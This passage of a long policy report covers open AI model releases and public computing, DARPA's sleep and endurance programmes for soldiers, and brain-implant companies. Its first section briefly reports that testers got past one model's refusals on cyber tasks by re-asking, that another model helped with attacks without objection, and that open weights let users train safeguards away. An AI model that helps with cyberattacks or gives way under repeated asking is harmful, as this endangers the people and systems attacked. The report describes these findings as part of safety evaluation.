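If all the companies stopped releasing models, people would keep the ones they had already downloaded, but these would soon be out of date. The Swiss have a reason to continue releasing models that doesn't depend on sales. Imanol Schlag, who helps lead Apertus, told an audience in Zurich that access to foreign AI is not guaranteed. Blick gives the example of Anthropic blocking Claude in June 2026 because of US export controls. A parliament can cut a public project's budget, but it has to explain that decision to voters.

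People worried about misuse have the opposite complaint, that a release is permanent. A developer that keeps its model's weights private can watch for criminals, ban them and fix weaknesses in its safeguards. Once the weights are public, the developer can do none of this, and users can train the safeguards away. The Apertus team filtered toxic and personal material out of the training data because it accepts that later safety training would be easy to reverse. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused a few of AISI's cyber tasks, but the testers got past the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3 helped with attacks without objecting.

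Joy feared this kind of spread when he wrote about dangerous knowledge in the hands of small groups. AISI treats the gap as time for defenders with the best closed models to fix flaws before attackers get similar tools. Those months protect hospitals from hackers, but they also preserve the incumbents' position. A sensible compromise would be to release most models quickly and hold back those with proven dangerous abilities. But somebody has to test the models, and a developer that decides alone can call a profitable model too dangerous to share.

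### Larger public projects

Apertus 2.0 is already in training and due in 2027. Schlag says it will be the largest model the team can train on its own machines. CSCS's Alps supercomputer has 10,752 AI chips, and the team estimates that it could repeat the training of Apertus 70B on 4,096 of them in about 90 days. Even if the team could use all the chips, which other scientists also need, and lost no efficiency, training a model with as much computing as GPT-5 would take about 11 months, and one with as much as Grok 4 would take seven years.

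In February 2025 the European Commission announced a much larger project, a €20 billion fund for AI "gigafactories", each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Private companies would help pay for the gigafactories and run them. The plan would add computing power in Europe without necessarily producing a public model, because a company could rent the chips and keep its model's weights secret. The EU could address this by reserving part of the computing power for models that anyone can download.

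American projects are smaller. In August 2025 the National Science Foundation and Nvidia promised the Allen Institute for AI $152 million to build fully open models for scientists. California's SB 53, the safety law that Anthropic endorsed, also provides for a public computing cluster called CalCompute, but only if the legislature funds it.

None of these projects has funding close to OpenAI's or Anthropic's. DeepSeek's low computing budget suggests they may not need it if they aim to stay a year or so behind. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) also calls for public and non-profit development, but of controllable tools and with legal limits on computing for everyone. A public laboratory that tried to match the leading companies would have to hurry as they do, and would have the same reasons to cut safety tests short.

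## Drugs and biology for soldiers at DARPA

The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, set out in the early 2000s to develop soldiers who could fight for days with little sleep or food. It has not publicly shown that any of its programmes achieved this. Ordinary stimulants help tired pilots, but someone under orders may not be able to refuse them. DARPA's biological research has probably done the most good through a grant to Moderna, which funded work on protecting people against disease rather than improving their performance.

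### A week without sleep

DARPA's *Continuous Assisted Performance (CAPS)* (2001) called for research proposals on ways to prevent the mental effects of sleep loss for about seven days. DARPA expected this to bring "operational dominance", because an enemy would still have to sleep. Projects would initially run for 18 months, and the most promising could continue for up to three more years.

According to Defense One's *Engineering Humans for War*, an extract from Annie Jacobsen's history of DARPA, the agency hired marine biologists to study whales and dolphins, which rest one half of the brain at a time. Other researchers tried existing drugs such as modafinil, a narcolepsy treatment.

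DARPA's *Preventing Sleep Deprivation* describes another of the agency's programmes, which had a more modest aim. Researchers at Columbia University had found that some people use brain pathways that keep working well without sleep, and hoped magnetic stimulation could help others learn to use them. The Salk Institute and the chocolate maker Mars studied a nutrient in cocoa. Other teams studied migrating birds, which fly for long periods without sleep and without apparent harm.

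The leading drug was CX717, an ampakine made by Cortex Pharmaceuticals. Ampakines strengthen the response of brain cells to glutamate, a chemical messenger. Porrino, Daunais and colleagues tested CX717 on rhesus monkeys in *Facilitation of Task Performance and Removal of the Effects of Sleep Deprivation* (2005). The researchers kept the monkeys awake for 30 to 36 hours with music, videos and company, and those given the drug did better on their tasks (*Clocking in Pillow Time without the Pillow*, 2005).

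DARPA soon presented this as a success. A set of slides, also called *Preventing Sleep Deprivation*, states that CX717 restored performance in people and worked better than all other agents in primates. DARPA boasted of going from the drug's mechanism to military trials in four years. The slides predate the result of the most important trial.

In that trial, volunteers worked four simulated night shifts from 11 p.m. to 7 a.m., with only four hours of sleep a day. SpaceWar's *DARPA To Sponsor Evaluation Of The AMPAKINE CX717* (2005) describes a comparison of three doses with a placebo, in which neither the volunteers nor the researchers knew who received which treatment. CX717 did no better than the placebo, according to Fierce Biotech's *Cortex shares plunge on CX717 failure*. Cortex suggested that the design might explain why the result differed from that of its earlier, positive study.

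*Ampakine (CX717) effects on performance and alertness during simulated night shift work* (2007) reports 48 volunteers, about 12 per group if the groups were equal. A trial that small could easily miss a slight benefit, but it should have detected anything close to what DARPA promised in its slides.

DARPA is still looking for ways to keep soldiers working on little sleep. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Researchers eye project to keep sleep-deprived warfighters alert* describes two newer projects. AWARE would combine drugs with near-infrared light to keep people alert without making them anxious or euphoric, and RESTORE aims to let soldiers manage on three hours of sleep a day. DARPA might have had better results in secret, since Jacobsen points out that it keeps some of its riskiest programmes hidden and that the status of the "super-soldier" work is murky. But it would have little reason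 to seek these projects if it had already found a way for soldiers to go a week without sleep.

### Metabolic Dominance gets a new name

The example of "metabolically dominant soldiers" used by Thomas, the critic of transhumanism, comes from another of these programmes. *Enhanced Warfighters* (Lin, Mehlman and Abney, 2013) quotes its goal as peak physical and mental performance for three to five days, around the clock, "without the need for calories". The paper also repeats a claim that it was a $3 billion initiative, but DARPA then spent about that much in total each year, so the programme probably cost far less.

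By February 2004 DARPA was about to rename Metabolic Dominance as Peak Soldier Performance, according to *DARPA Goal* (2004). Persistence in Combat, a project to keep wounded soldiers fighting, had already become Soldier Self-Care. The new names sounded more medical, but the research itself may not have changed.

The work was more ordinary than the slogan. DARPA's *Peak Soldier Performance Program Participants* lists 11 contracts. Two were for ketones, which the body makes from fat when carbohydrate runs short and which might serve as extra fuel. Two others were for cooling the palms, where blood flows close to the skin and can lose heat quickly. Researchers also studied muscle fatigue and quercetin, a compound found in apples and onions.

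Some of this work led to published results that were useful for athletes, but they fell far short of the original goal of having soldiers go five days without food. At Appalachian State University, David Nieman's team gave quercetin or a placebo to 40 cyclists before and after three days of hard exercise. In the following two weeks, one of the 20 on quercetin caught a respiratory infection, compared with nine of the 20 on the placebo. Oxford researchers later tested a ketone drink developed from the DARPA work. Eight trained athletes cycled about 2% further in half an hour after taking it with carbohydrate than after taking carbohydrate alone.

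### How much a small improvement is worth in battle

*Human Performance* (Williams, 2008), a report on whether enemies might use enhancement, argues against the idea that a 2% gain could decide a battle the way it can decide a bicycle race. The report comes from JASON, a group of scientists who advise the Pentagon. It uses a simple model that the engineer Frederick Lanchester devised in 1916, in which each side loses people at a rate that depends on the number of its opponents and how effective each one is.

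Suppose 1,000 soldiers fight 1,000 opponents, and each soldier is four times as effective as an opponent. The more effective side destroys the other and suffers 134 casualties. A drug that makes its soldiers 5% more effective would reduce that to 127, but their commander could get about the same improvement by bringing 25 more soldiers. Seven fewer casualties would matter a great deal to the soldiers' families, but they wouldn't change who wins, and the drug's side effects could cancel the gain.

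Elite sport is different because competitors are so close together at the extreme end of human ability that a tiny improvement can move an athlete past nearly everyone else. JASON estimated that drugs helped East Germany compete with countries ten times its size. It warned special forces not to think of themselves as Olympians, because they rarely fight an equally elite opponent in a fair contest.

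Sleep was the one exception JASON found. Soldiers who needed less sleep would have more time to fight and would fight better because they would be less tired. In the model, cutting the need from eight hours to six reduces casualties by about a fifth. If soldiers needed as little sleep as a giraffe, less than two hours, casualties would fall by half, and the enemy would need about 40% more troops to compensate.

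DARPA had therefore chosen a sensible target, but JASON thought success unlikely in the near future because nobody knew why people need sleep. The model also suits open battle between two armies, but JASON expected the United States to face mostly roadside bombs and surprise attacks, and being awake helps less against a well-hidden bomb.

JASON was also too confident about drugs. Five months after the failed CX717 trial was published, the group wrote that new drugs of this kind would "certainly have extensive off-label use" once approved. CX717 has never reached the market.

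### Stimulants that do work

Armies were using stimulants before DARPA existed. American, British and German forces took amphetamines in the Second World War. One helicopter pilot recalled that they were available "like candy" in Vietnam. Lin and colleagues cite a survey of 464 American fighter pilots from the 1991 Gulf War, in which 57% said they had taken the amphetamine Dexedrine at least once, and 61% of those who had taken it thought it essential to their missions. The air force banned amphetamines later in 1991, but allowed them again in 1996 when pilots were flying long missions over eastern Europe.

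Researchers have since compared modafinil with Dexedrine (dextroamphetamine). *The effects of modafinil on aviator performance* (Caldwell, Smythe and colleagues, 1999) used a helicopter simulator. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL, 2004) tested fighter pilots, and Estrada (2012) tested both drugs on army helicopter pilots.

| Study | Pilots | Hours awake | Drug and dose | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
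| Caldwell and colleagues | 6 | 40 | Modafinil, 200 mg three times | Better than placebo on four of six manoeuvres, with some nausea and dizziness |
| AFRL | 10 | 37 | Modafinil, 100 mg three times | Flying and alertness declined less than without the drug |
| Estrada | 18 | 40 | Modafinil, 100 mg, or dextroamphetamine, 5 mg, three times | Both kept pilots more alert than placebo, with no side effects that worried the researchers |

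These studies are small, but they agree with a 2006 review by Nancy Wesensten of the Walter Reed Army Institute of Research. *Effects of Modafinil on Cognitive Performance and Alertness During Sleep Deprivation* found that modafinil could restore sleep-deprived, healthy adults to their rested level with few adverse effects. But in an earlier trial, Wesensten and her colleagues had found that 600 mg of caffeine, about six cups of coffee, worked about as well as 400 mg of modafinil.

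The drugs restored abilities that the pilots had lost, which is evidence that they can lengthen a pilot's working day. The studies don't show that a rested pilot would fly better on them. Being alert also doesn't guarantee good shooting. JASON describes a test on 68 Navy SEALs in training, whose share of missed targets rose from about 3% to 35% after 72 hours with almost no sleep. Caffeine greatly improved their reactions but only slightly improved their marksmanship.

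### The bombing at Tarnak Farm

On the night of 17 April 2002, Majors Harry Schmidt and William Umbach of the Illinois Air National Guard were flying back from a long patrol over Afghanistan in two F-16s. Near Kandahar they saw gunfire on the ground. It came from Canadian soldiers training at a range called Tarnak Farm, but the pilots thought they were under fire. An air controller told Schmidt to hold fire. Seconds later Schmidt said he was acting in self-defence and dropped a 500-pound bomb, which killed four Canadians and wounded eight.

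Both pilots had taken Dexedrine. At the time, the air force issued 10 mg for every four hours of flying on long single-pilot missions. When the air force charged the two men with manslaughter, their lawyers argued that the pills might have impaired their judgement. The air force replied that the pills were safe and that pilots took them voluntarily.

No court decided who was right. The air force dropped the manslaughter charges. In 2004 a general found Schmidt guilty of dereliction of duty, fined him about $5,700 and reprimanded him for "arrogance and a lack of flight discipline". Umbach received a reprimand and retired.

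The studies of pilots can't settle the question either. Estrada found that dextroamphetamine preserved judgement and the perception of risk, but the study used half the air force's dose, and pilots in a simulator don't believe that anyone is trying to kill them. The pilots in the accident might also have made the same mistake from tiredness without the pills. We can't tell from one accident whether the pills cause more deaths than they prevent. We would need to compare records of long missions flown with and without them.

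The defence had a stronger point about choice. The consent form that air force pilots signed said they could decline the pills, but it also warned that a commander could judge a pilot unfit to fly the mission if he declined when the drug seemed necessary. This is a reasonable safety rule, since a pilot who can't stay awake shouldn't be flying, but it also gives an ambitious pilot whose colleagues are all taking the pills a strong reason to sign.

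### When a soldier may refuse

American troops generally can't refuse a lawful order to take a vaccine or drug that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has approved for the purpose. They have more protection when the product is experimental or the armed forces want to use it for an unapproved purpose. Two disputes produced most of these rules.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, the Pentagon feared that Iraq would use nerve gas and germ weapons. It wanted to give troops pyridostigmine bromide, a pill that makes treatment for one nerve agent more effective, and a vaccine against botulinum toxin. The FDA had approved neither for this use. In December 1990, the FDA allowed the Pentagon to give them without the troops' consent when getting consent was "not feasible" in combat. About 250,000 troops took the pills. Many veterans later fell ill, and poor records of who had taken what made it harder to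 find out whether the pills were a cause.

Congress then took the decision away from the Pentagon. Under a law it passed in 1997 and strengthened the next year, only the president can waive consent for an unapproved use in a military operation, and the president must give a written reason for doing so.

A dispute over the anthrax vaccine tested the new law. The Pentagon made the vaccine compulsory in 1998 and punished hundreds of people who refused it. Six of those affected sued, arguing that the FDA had never properly approved it against inhaled anthrax, the form a weapon would use. In December 2003 a federal judge agreed and stopped the compulsory injections, writing that the country could not use its troops as "guinea pigs for experimental drugs". The FDA completed its approval two years later, and the Pentagon again made the vaccine compulsory for many troops.

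Soldiers changed a Pentagon policy through the courts, but only for a few years. The law stops protecting soldiers once the FDA approves the product, as happened in their case. In August 2021 the Pentagon waited for full approval of the first Covid-19 vaccine before ordering all service members to be vaccinated. It later discharged about 8,000 who refused, and Congress ended the requirement in December 2022.

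Even where the law requires consent, a soldier may not be free to give it. In *Developing the Super Soldier* (edited by Braun, von Hlatky and Nossal, 2018), James Ness and Steve Kornguth argue that soldiers can't be properly informed about long-term effects that nobody yet knows, and that they are used to obeying authority. As a partial remedy, Catherine and George Annas (cited by Lin and colleagues) suggest that soldiers take enhancements only on the advice of a doctor whom no commander can order to prescribe them. It would also help if soldiers who declined could keep their rank and prospects, even if they had to sit out a particular mission.

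### Fear of what other countries are doing

Rivalry between states puts pressure on these protections. Davis, Dajee and Bhayana (2025) argue in *Augmentation Nation*, a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, that the United States leads in the underlying science but has no single strategy for using it. DARPA spent less than 4% of its 2024 budget on biotechnology, and other agencies pursue their own projects. They think China can move faster because its army, universities and companies follow one plan, with fewer ethical limits. They say Russia has less advanced science but has been more willing to give soldiers drugs.

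Their warning that "delay is decline" goes further than their evidence. Much of what they say about China describes what its army reportedly studies or could do by 2030, and they don't identify any unit of enhanced soldiers in service. One of their examples is the Chinese scientist who edited the genes of human embryos in 2018. He worked outside the army, and a Chinese court sent him to prison for three years.

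The paper itself recognises the danger of a race in which each side enhances its soldiers because it fears that the other will. Thomas described the same pressure among students, but a government can order its soldiers to keep up. JASON's model offers some reassurance, since a country that falls slightly behind in most kinds of enhancement would lose very little.

US allies have also taken an interest in enhancing soldiers. Britain's defence ministry bought 24,000 modafinil tablets in 2004. France accepts some enhancement, but its defence ethics committee recommended banning any that would affect a soldier's free will in deciding to fire. Davis and colleagues want the United States and its allies to agree on similar limits, including a ban on enhancement without consent.

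Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions probably doesn't protect a country's own volunteers from medical procedures that their health doesn't require. The article that has been read as forbidding such procedures, even with consent, protects people whom an enemy holds or who are otherwise detained because of the conflict. The United States has also never ratified the protocol.

### From a military grant to a Covid-19 vaccine

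In October 2013 DARPA awarded Moderna up to $25 million to develop medicines from messenger RNA, the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins. DARPA wanted to protect troops against unfamiliar diseases and biological weapons. Injected RNA would make a person's cells produce antibodies within days, so doctors wouldn't have to wait years for a conventional drug. By 2019 Moderna had shown in a small trial that this could work in people, with an antibody against the chikungunya virus.

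Its Covid-19 vaccine used related technology, but the RNA carried instructions for a viral protein, which trained the immune system to make its own antibodies. American regulators authorised it in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence.

Oliver Watson and colleagues at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 vaccines together prevented 19.8 million deaths in their first year of use. John Ioannidis and colleagues later estimated only 2.5 million from 2020 to 2024, because they assumed that the virus was less deadly and the vaccines less protective. The data company Airfinity used the Imperial model to estimate that Moderna's vaccine prevented about 1.7 million deaths. If the lower total is more accurate, Moderna's share would be in the hundreds of thousands, which is still a large benefit to civilians.

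DARPA deserves only part of the credit for Moderna's vaccine. AstraZeneca had already paid Moderna $240 million in March 2013, nearly ten times DARPA's maximum offer. Government scientists at the National Institutes of Health helped design the vaccine, and another federal agency spent nearly $1 billion on its development and trials. BioNTech and Pfizer also produced an RNA vaccine, slightly earlier, so the world would probably have had one without DARPA's grant. But it would have had fewer doses at a time when every manufacturer was struggling to make enough.

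This is the best evidence that research with a military aim can serve everyone. It is weaker evidence for research on human enhancement, because the vaccine only prevents a disease. DARPA's programmes on sleep and endurance have produced nothing comparable.

Moderna made a profit of $12.2 billion on revenue of $18.5 billion in 2021. Its revenue rose to $19.3 billion in 2022, then fell to $3.2 billion in 2024 as demand for its COVID-19 vaccine collapsed. People who received the vaccine may have gained far more than Moderna did, as Nordhaus's estimate for innovation in general would suggest.

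But people in poor countries had to wait. By October 2021, according to Airfinity figures in the *New York Times*, about one million doses of Moderna's vaccine had reached low-income countries, compared with 8.4 million of Pfizer's and 25 million of Johnson & Johnson's. Some middle-income countries, including Botswana and Colombia, said they were paying $27 to $30 a dose, while the US government paid $15 to $16.50. Deliveries then improved, and Moderna said that about a quarter of the 807 million doses it shipped in 2021 went to low- and middle-income countries, but that figure combines the poorest countries with the much larger group of middle-income ones.

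Watson and colleagues estimated that vaccines would have prevented 45% more deaths in low-income countries if each country had vaccinated a fifth of its people by the end of 2021. Moderna was only one of several companies responsible for the vaccine shortage in these countries, and rich governments had bought most of the early supply. Moderna promised not to enforce its Covid-19 patents during the pandemic, but other manufacturers also needed its technical knowledge to make the vaccine quickly.

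DARPA had little reason in 2013 to negotiate over a vaccine that didn't exist. But by 2020 Moderna needed public money for its trials and a buyer for its first doses, so the US government could have required the company to teach other manufacturers to make the vaccine or to supply the poorest countries at cost. Instead, the government used its bargaining power mainly to secure doses for Americans.

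## Brain implants, from military research to private companies

A brain-computer interface (BCI) reads brain signals to control a machine, or sends signals to the brain to change its activity. DARPA paid for much of the early research, partly because it hoped soldiers would one day operate weapons by thought. Private companies now run several of the largest implant trials. Dozens of paralysed people have used implants to control computers, but healthy people still have little reason to want the surgery.

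### From nerve signals to a moving cursor

When someone tries to move a hand, neurons fire in the part of the brain that controls movement, even if a spinal injury stops the signal from reaching the muscles. Each firing makes a tiny electrical pulse that a nearby electrode can pick up. A chip counts the pulses, and a program called a decoder turns the counts into a command.

Suppose a neuron fires 10 times a second when the user is at rest, and two more times a second for each centimetre per second of rightward cursor speed the user intends. If it fires 16 times in a second, the decoder estimates an intended speed of three centimetres per second. One neuron is too erratic to rely on, so the decoder combines many and gives most weight to those that predict movement best.

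Engineers find these weights through calibration. They ask the user to imagine certain movements, record the neurons' activity and adjust the decoder until its output matches the intended movement. Defense Media Network explains that the user then sees the cursor's errors and learns to produce clearer signals, while the software keeps adjusting to the user. Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, found the long sessions tedious but rewarding, according to R7's *Primeiro paciente com implante cerebral de Elon Musk*.

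Researchers often measure control in bits per second, a score that rises with speed and falls with mistakes. On a grid of 1,025 squares, each correct choice earns 10 bits and each wrong one cancels a correct one. A user who gets 60 right and three wrong in a minute scores 57 × 10 ÷ 60, or 9.5 bits per second.

Electrodes pick up clearer signals the closer they are to neurons, but placing them closer is riskier. A headset needs no surgery, but the skull blurs the signal. Synchron's Stentrode, a mesh tube that doctors guide up the jugular vein, rests in a blood vessel beside the brain and picks up the combined activity of many neurons. Neuralink's surgeons open the skull, and a robot inserts threads carrying more than 1,000 electrodes to within microns of individual neurons, as UCLH Biomedical Research Centre's *Seven patients now participating in Neuralink trial* describes.

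Threads also damage the brain tissue they record from. Doug Weber, a neural engineer who managed programmes at DARPA, said in Defense One's *The Pentagon’s Push to Program Soldiers’ Brains* that repeated bleeding and healing makes the surrounding cells sick, and that electrodes in the brain fail after months or years. Neuralink has patented a possible alternative, in which neurons grown outside the body would lie on the brain's surface and grow into it (Inside BCI's *Neuralink is granted a US patent on a brain interface* (2026)).

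Paradromics, a Neuralink rival that also uses penetrating electrodes, claims to have measured more than 200 bits per second in sheep that were listening to tones. That is 10 to 20 times what Neuralink's trials have shown and at least 100 times Synchron's reported performance, but it doesn't show that a person could control a computer at that speed.

### DARPA's route from healing to enhancement

DARPA stated its military aim in its 2003 strategic plan, which described fighters who "only need use the power of their thoughts to do things at great distances" (quoted in Moreno, 2004, *DARPA on Your Mind*). By then, researchers in its Brain-Machine Interfaces programme had shown that a monkey could move a robot arm using only signals from its brain.

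A later programme, Revolutionizing Prosthetics, built artificial arms for wounded soldiers. In 2012 Jan Scheuermann, who was paralysed from the neck down, fed herself chocolate with a robot arm controlled through a brain implant. She later used the implant to fly a simulated F-35 fighter.

Defense One presents the flight as a sign of DARPA's real purpose, and says officials had recast their brain research as medicine after mind-controlled weapons became a public-relations problem. Defense Media Network, in a much more sympathetic account, says Scheuermann chose the cockpit herself because she wanted to escape her wheelchair. Both could be true, since she had her own reasons for flying and DARPA learned that an implant made for a robot arm could also control an aircraft.

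DARPA also tested abilities that people don't normally have. Another volunteer, Nathan, had infrared sensors on his artificial hand, and his brain implant turned their readings into a feeling like touch. In separate experiments, electrodes replayed patients' own brain signals and improved their recall. These were small demonstrations in people who already had electrodes in their brains, and they don't show that a healthy person would gain enough to justify surgery.

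The Next-Generation Nonsurgical Neurotechnology (N3) programme was openly meant for healthy service members. DARPA announced it in 2018 and chose six teams the following year. It wanted a device that needed no surgery and could read from and write to 16 separate spots within 16 cubic millimetres of brain in 50 milliseconds. Suggested uses included controlling drones and defending computer networks.

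N3 led to laboratory work, but no team appears to have publicly shown a device that meets this target in a person. A team led by Rice University gave fruit flies a gene that made certain neurons sensitive to heat and injected magnetic particles into their brains. A magnetic field then made the flies spread their wings in about half a second. Using this method on a soldier would require genetically altering neurons and putting particles in the brain, so it wouldn't be a minor procedure even without surgery. Johns Hopkins researchers used light to detect tiny movements of active brain tissue through the scalp and skull, but that method only reads signals.

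DARPA's funding also helped today's companies. The agency paid for early tests of the Stentrode in sheep and awarded Paradromics up to $18 million in 2017. DJ Seo, one of Neuralink's founders, had worked on DARPA-funded wireless sensors at Berkeley. There is no public evidence that DARPA directs any of these companies, though US law generally gives the government a free licence to use inventions it has paid for.

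### Neuralink, Synchron and Merge Labs in late 2026

The three companies have very different amounts of money and evidence.

| | Neuralink | Synchron | Merge Labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest known funding round | $650 million, June 2025 | $200 million, November 2025 | $252 million, January 2026 |
| Valuation | $9 billion in that round; up to $42 billion in share sales in summer 2026 | Nearly $1 billion | Undisclosed |
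| Investors include | Founders Fund, Sequoia, Qatar's sovereign wealth fund | Khosla Ventures, funds of Bill Gates and Jeff Bezos | OpenAI, Bain Capital, Gabe Newell |
| People implanted | More than 30 | 10 with the first version, some with the second | None reported |
| Regulatory status | Pivotal trial allowed, no approval to sell | Early trial paused, no approval to sell | Early research |

Neuralink announced on 25 November that the FDA had allowed a pivotal trial, the larger study a company needs before it can ask to sell an implant. Engadget's *Neuralink receives FDA approval for 'pivotal' brain implant trial in ALS patients* (2026) reports that the trial will enroll people with ALS, a disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling movement, but that Neuralink hasn't said how many.

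Neuralink reports that several participants have reached 8 to 10 bits per second, the range of an able-bodied person using a mouse, and that some have typed up to 40 words a minute by imagining finger movements. It also reports no serious harm from the device. Journals have not reviewed these results, which the fan site Tesla Mag collected in *Neuralink* (2026).

About 85% of Arbaugh's electrodes came loose within weeks of his surgery in January 2024. Neuralink restored his control by changing the software, and says its later fixes improved the signal in 18 of the next 20 participants. Elon Musk promised "high-volume production" and almost entirely automated surgery for 2026, according to the Becker's Hospital Review article *Elon Musk*. But Neuralink had 21 participants in late January and just over 30 in November, an increase of about one a month.

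Synchron's implant picks up less signal but requires easier surgery. Ten people received it in the company's first two trials. In the Australian trial, signals stayed stable for a year and all four participants learned to control a computer (MassDevice). In the American trial, none of the six patients died or became permanently more disabled because of the device within a year, according to Synchron. Ten people are too few to rule out even a common danger. If each patient had a one-in-four chance of serious harm, there would still be about a 6% chance that all ten would escape it.

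The second version of Synchron's implant, the Stentrode, is wireless. This year the company stopped recruiting for its trial after finding a fault in the cable between the implant and its electronics. It says it made the decision itself and found no safety problem. Infobae's *Synchron, rival de Neuralink, frenó las pruebas de su implante cerebral* (2026), relaying *Wired*, adds that the company is cutting jobs. Its chief executive still expects the Stentrode to become a first-choice therapy.

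Merge Labs plans to reach neurons with molecules and ultrasound instead of implants in brain tissue. It would read brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood flow, according to Infobae's *Nueva startup de Sam Altman de tecnología cerebral con chips* (2026). Its founders, who include OpenAI's Sam Altman, think of the project "in decades rather than years" (Observer's *Sam Altman’s Latest Startup Takes On Elon Musk’s Neuralink* (2026)).

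Altman will sit on Merge's board, and OpenAI is an investor and research partner. OpenAI describes BCIs as the next step after the keyboard, mouse and touchscreen. If Merge succeeds, OpenAI could gain a new way for customers to reach its products, as well as a return on its investment.

None of the three was first to market. In early 2026, China approved a system from the Shanghai company Neuracle for restoring some hand movement after spinal injury. Fierce Biotech's *Epia Neuro launches with BCI device to help stroke patients* (2026) calls this the world's first commercial approval.

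### Where treatment ends and promises begin

A brain implant can greatly benefit someone who can't move. Bradford Smith, who has ALS, used to communicate through an eye-tracking device. It worked best in dark rooms, so he could hardly use it outdoors, according to ALS News Today's *1st ALS patient to get Neuralink brain implant finds new voice*. Neuralink's implant let him communicate in daylight.

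Smith's account also shows why the pivotal trial ought to compare the implant with an eye tracker, which needs no surgery. Showing that a paralysed person can move a cursor doesn't require a control group, but insurers will want to know how much better the implant works. Most trials so far have been small and had no comparison group.

A headset that helps stroke patients recover their own movement has a narrower purpose than Neuralink's implant, which lets users control a machine, but there is better evidence that it works. Kandu's *BCI Study Published in Stroke* (2026) describes a publicly sponsored trial that compared the headset with ordinary home exercises in 62 people. After 12 weeks, about 56% of the headset group had made a worthwhile improvement in arm movement, compared with about 10% of the exercise group.

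Healthy people can already control a cursor with a mouse about as fast as Neuralink's participants can with an implant, so they would risk brain surgery for almost no benefit. Neuralink still hopes to serve people without disabilities, and Musk has talked of "a kind of symbiosis with artificial intelligence" (Freethink's *Elon Musk’s Neuralink has implanted its first device in a human being*). Paradromics says its technology will "restore and enhance" human abilities. Merge aims to join human and artificial intelligence, which goes beyond treatment from the start.

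Some reports make enhancement sound closer than it is. UNIAN's *Творець ChatGPT зайнявся розробкою технології об'єднання мозку людини з ШІ* says Neuralink plans to give implants to healthy people by 2030, but it wrongly says the FDA has approved the company's implant for blindness. The FDA has only given the implant a "breakthrough" designation, which entitles it to closer attention during development and review.

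### Second Sight and the people it left behind

Second Sight, a Californian company, sold the Argus II to people blinded by retinitis pigmentosa, an inherited disease. A camera on the user's glasses sent images to a processor the user carried, and the processor sent signals to 60 electrodes on the retina. Users saw patches of light, enough for some to find a door or a kerb. The National Eye Institute and the Department of Energy had helped fund the technology.

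The FDA approved the Argus II implant in 2013. It cost about $150,000, not including surgery and training, and Medicare, the public insurance programme for older and disabled Americans, covered it in parts of the country. But few people were suitable for it, and sales stayed low. Second Sight stopped making the Argus II in 2019 to concentrate on a brain implant, then laid off most of its staff in March 2020 when it ran short of money.

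More than 350 people had received its implants by then. In 2022 Eliza Strickland and Mark Harris described in *IEEE Spectrum* what had happened to some of them. When Jeroen Perk broke his processor, the company could no longer repair it, and he had to find a spare himself. Ross Doerr needed a brain scan but couldn't get the company's advice on whether an MRI was safe with his implant, so he had a different scan.

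Second Sight could save money by ending support, but its users had to either keep a device that no longer worked in their eye or have another operation to remove it. The company may have had no affordable alternative by 2020, which is a reason to arrange support before the first operation, while there is still money to pay for it.

Patients can also lose a device that works. Rita Leggett, an Australian with epilepsy, had an implant that warned her of seizures. When its maker, NeuroVista, ran out of money, she offered to buy it, but surgeons eventually removed it. Universities also end trials, and public grants can run out too.

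### Laws on support and brain data

Since January 2025, European Union rules have required manufacturers to give at least six months' warning before they stop supplying a medical device whose loss could seriously harm patients, unless the circumstances are exceptional. Such a warning might have given Argus users time to collect spare parts. The rules don't require companies to keep repairing implants, and a bankrupt company could hardly do so.

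The United States has no general law that makes manufacturers support an implant for the patient's lifetime. A 2024 consensus statement in *JAMA Network Open* defined abandonment to include failing to support a neurological device before the end of its stated life. Ethicists and patients' advocates have proposed funds to pay for care after a manufacturer goes bankrupt, and deposits of software and designs that another firm could use. Both would be needed, because using the designs would require money to pay engineers.

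Lawmakers have done more to protect brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information drawn from it. In 2023 its Supreme Court ordered the headset maker Emotiv to delete a former senator's brain data. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. In September 2025 three US senators proposed the MIND Act, which would have the Federal Trade Commission study what national rules should cover.

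The state laws mainly address consumer products. California's law exempts information collected in clinical trials, so Neuralink's participants must rely on their consent forms and the rules for medical research. Colorado's law covers neural data only when a company uses it, or intends to use it, to identify someone. A company might therefore infer a person's mood from recordings without triggering the law's special protection for neural data.

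### Faster treatment or a captive market?

Supporters of private investment can point to how quickly Neuralink has expanded its human trials. BrainGate, the leading academic programme, reported on 14 people who received implants between 2004 and 2021. Neuralink has given implants to more than twice as many people in under three years, using a wireless device that works at home.

But BrainGate began at a company, Cyberkinetics, which ran out of money. Hospitals and universities then kept the trials going, largely with public grants. Public money still supports the companies too. The US National Institutes of Health helped fund Synchron's American trial, and Australian taxpayers supplied A$54 million of Synchron's latest A$308 million round, or about 18%, according to a headline on the company's news page. Private investors have sped up work that public funders were still supporting.

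On the opposite reading, medical use opens a market on its owners' terms. This could be true even if the companies serve patients well. Neuralink needs its implants to work for patients so that it can win approval and attract customers. Bloomberg reported in 2025 that the company hoped to implant its devices in 20,000 people a year by 2031 and earn more than $1 billion, assuming insurers paid about $50,000 per operation. Once surgeons, factories and payment systems were in place for patients, selling to healthy people would be much easier.

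Patients can compare companies before surgery, but switching afterwards may mean another operation, so the implant's maker could then charge more for software, repairs or replacement parts. The initial price therefore won't show which reading is right. A fall in the total price of an implant and ten years of service would be good evidence for the optimistic reading, while a cheap operation followed by rising subscription fees would support the critics.

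Americans disabled by ALS can get Medicare without the usual two-year wait, so the government may become one of Neuralink's main customers. Medicare could then bargain for long-term support for the implants, which individual patients can't easily do. If it paid only for the operation, its patients could later lose that support, as users of the Argus retinal implant did.

Owning the hardware would be of little use to patients unless they could also get their data, a working copy of the decoder and permission for another company to service the implant. Apple has taken a first step toward compatibility with a standard way for implants to control its phones and tablets, and Synchron uses it. The standard makes it easier for patients to change phones, but they still can't have a different company take over their implant.

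## The human genome: a public project against a company

In the 1990s, the Human Genome Project, funded by governments and a medical charity, and a company called Celera both set out to read all of human DNA. They offered researchers much the same knowledge on different terms, so economists could measure how much the terms affected later work. AI and brain implants don't allow such a close comparison of public and corporate control.

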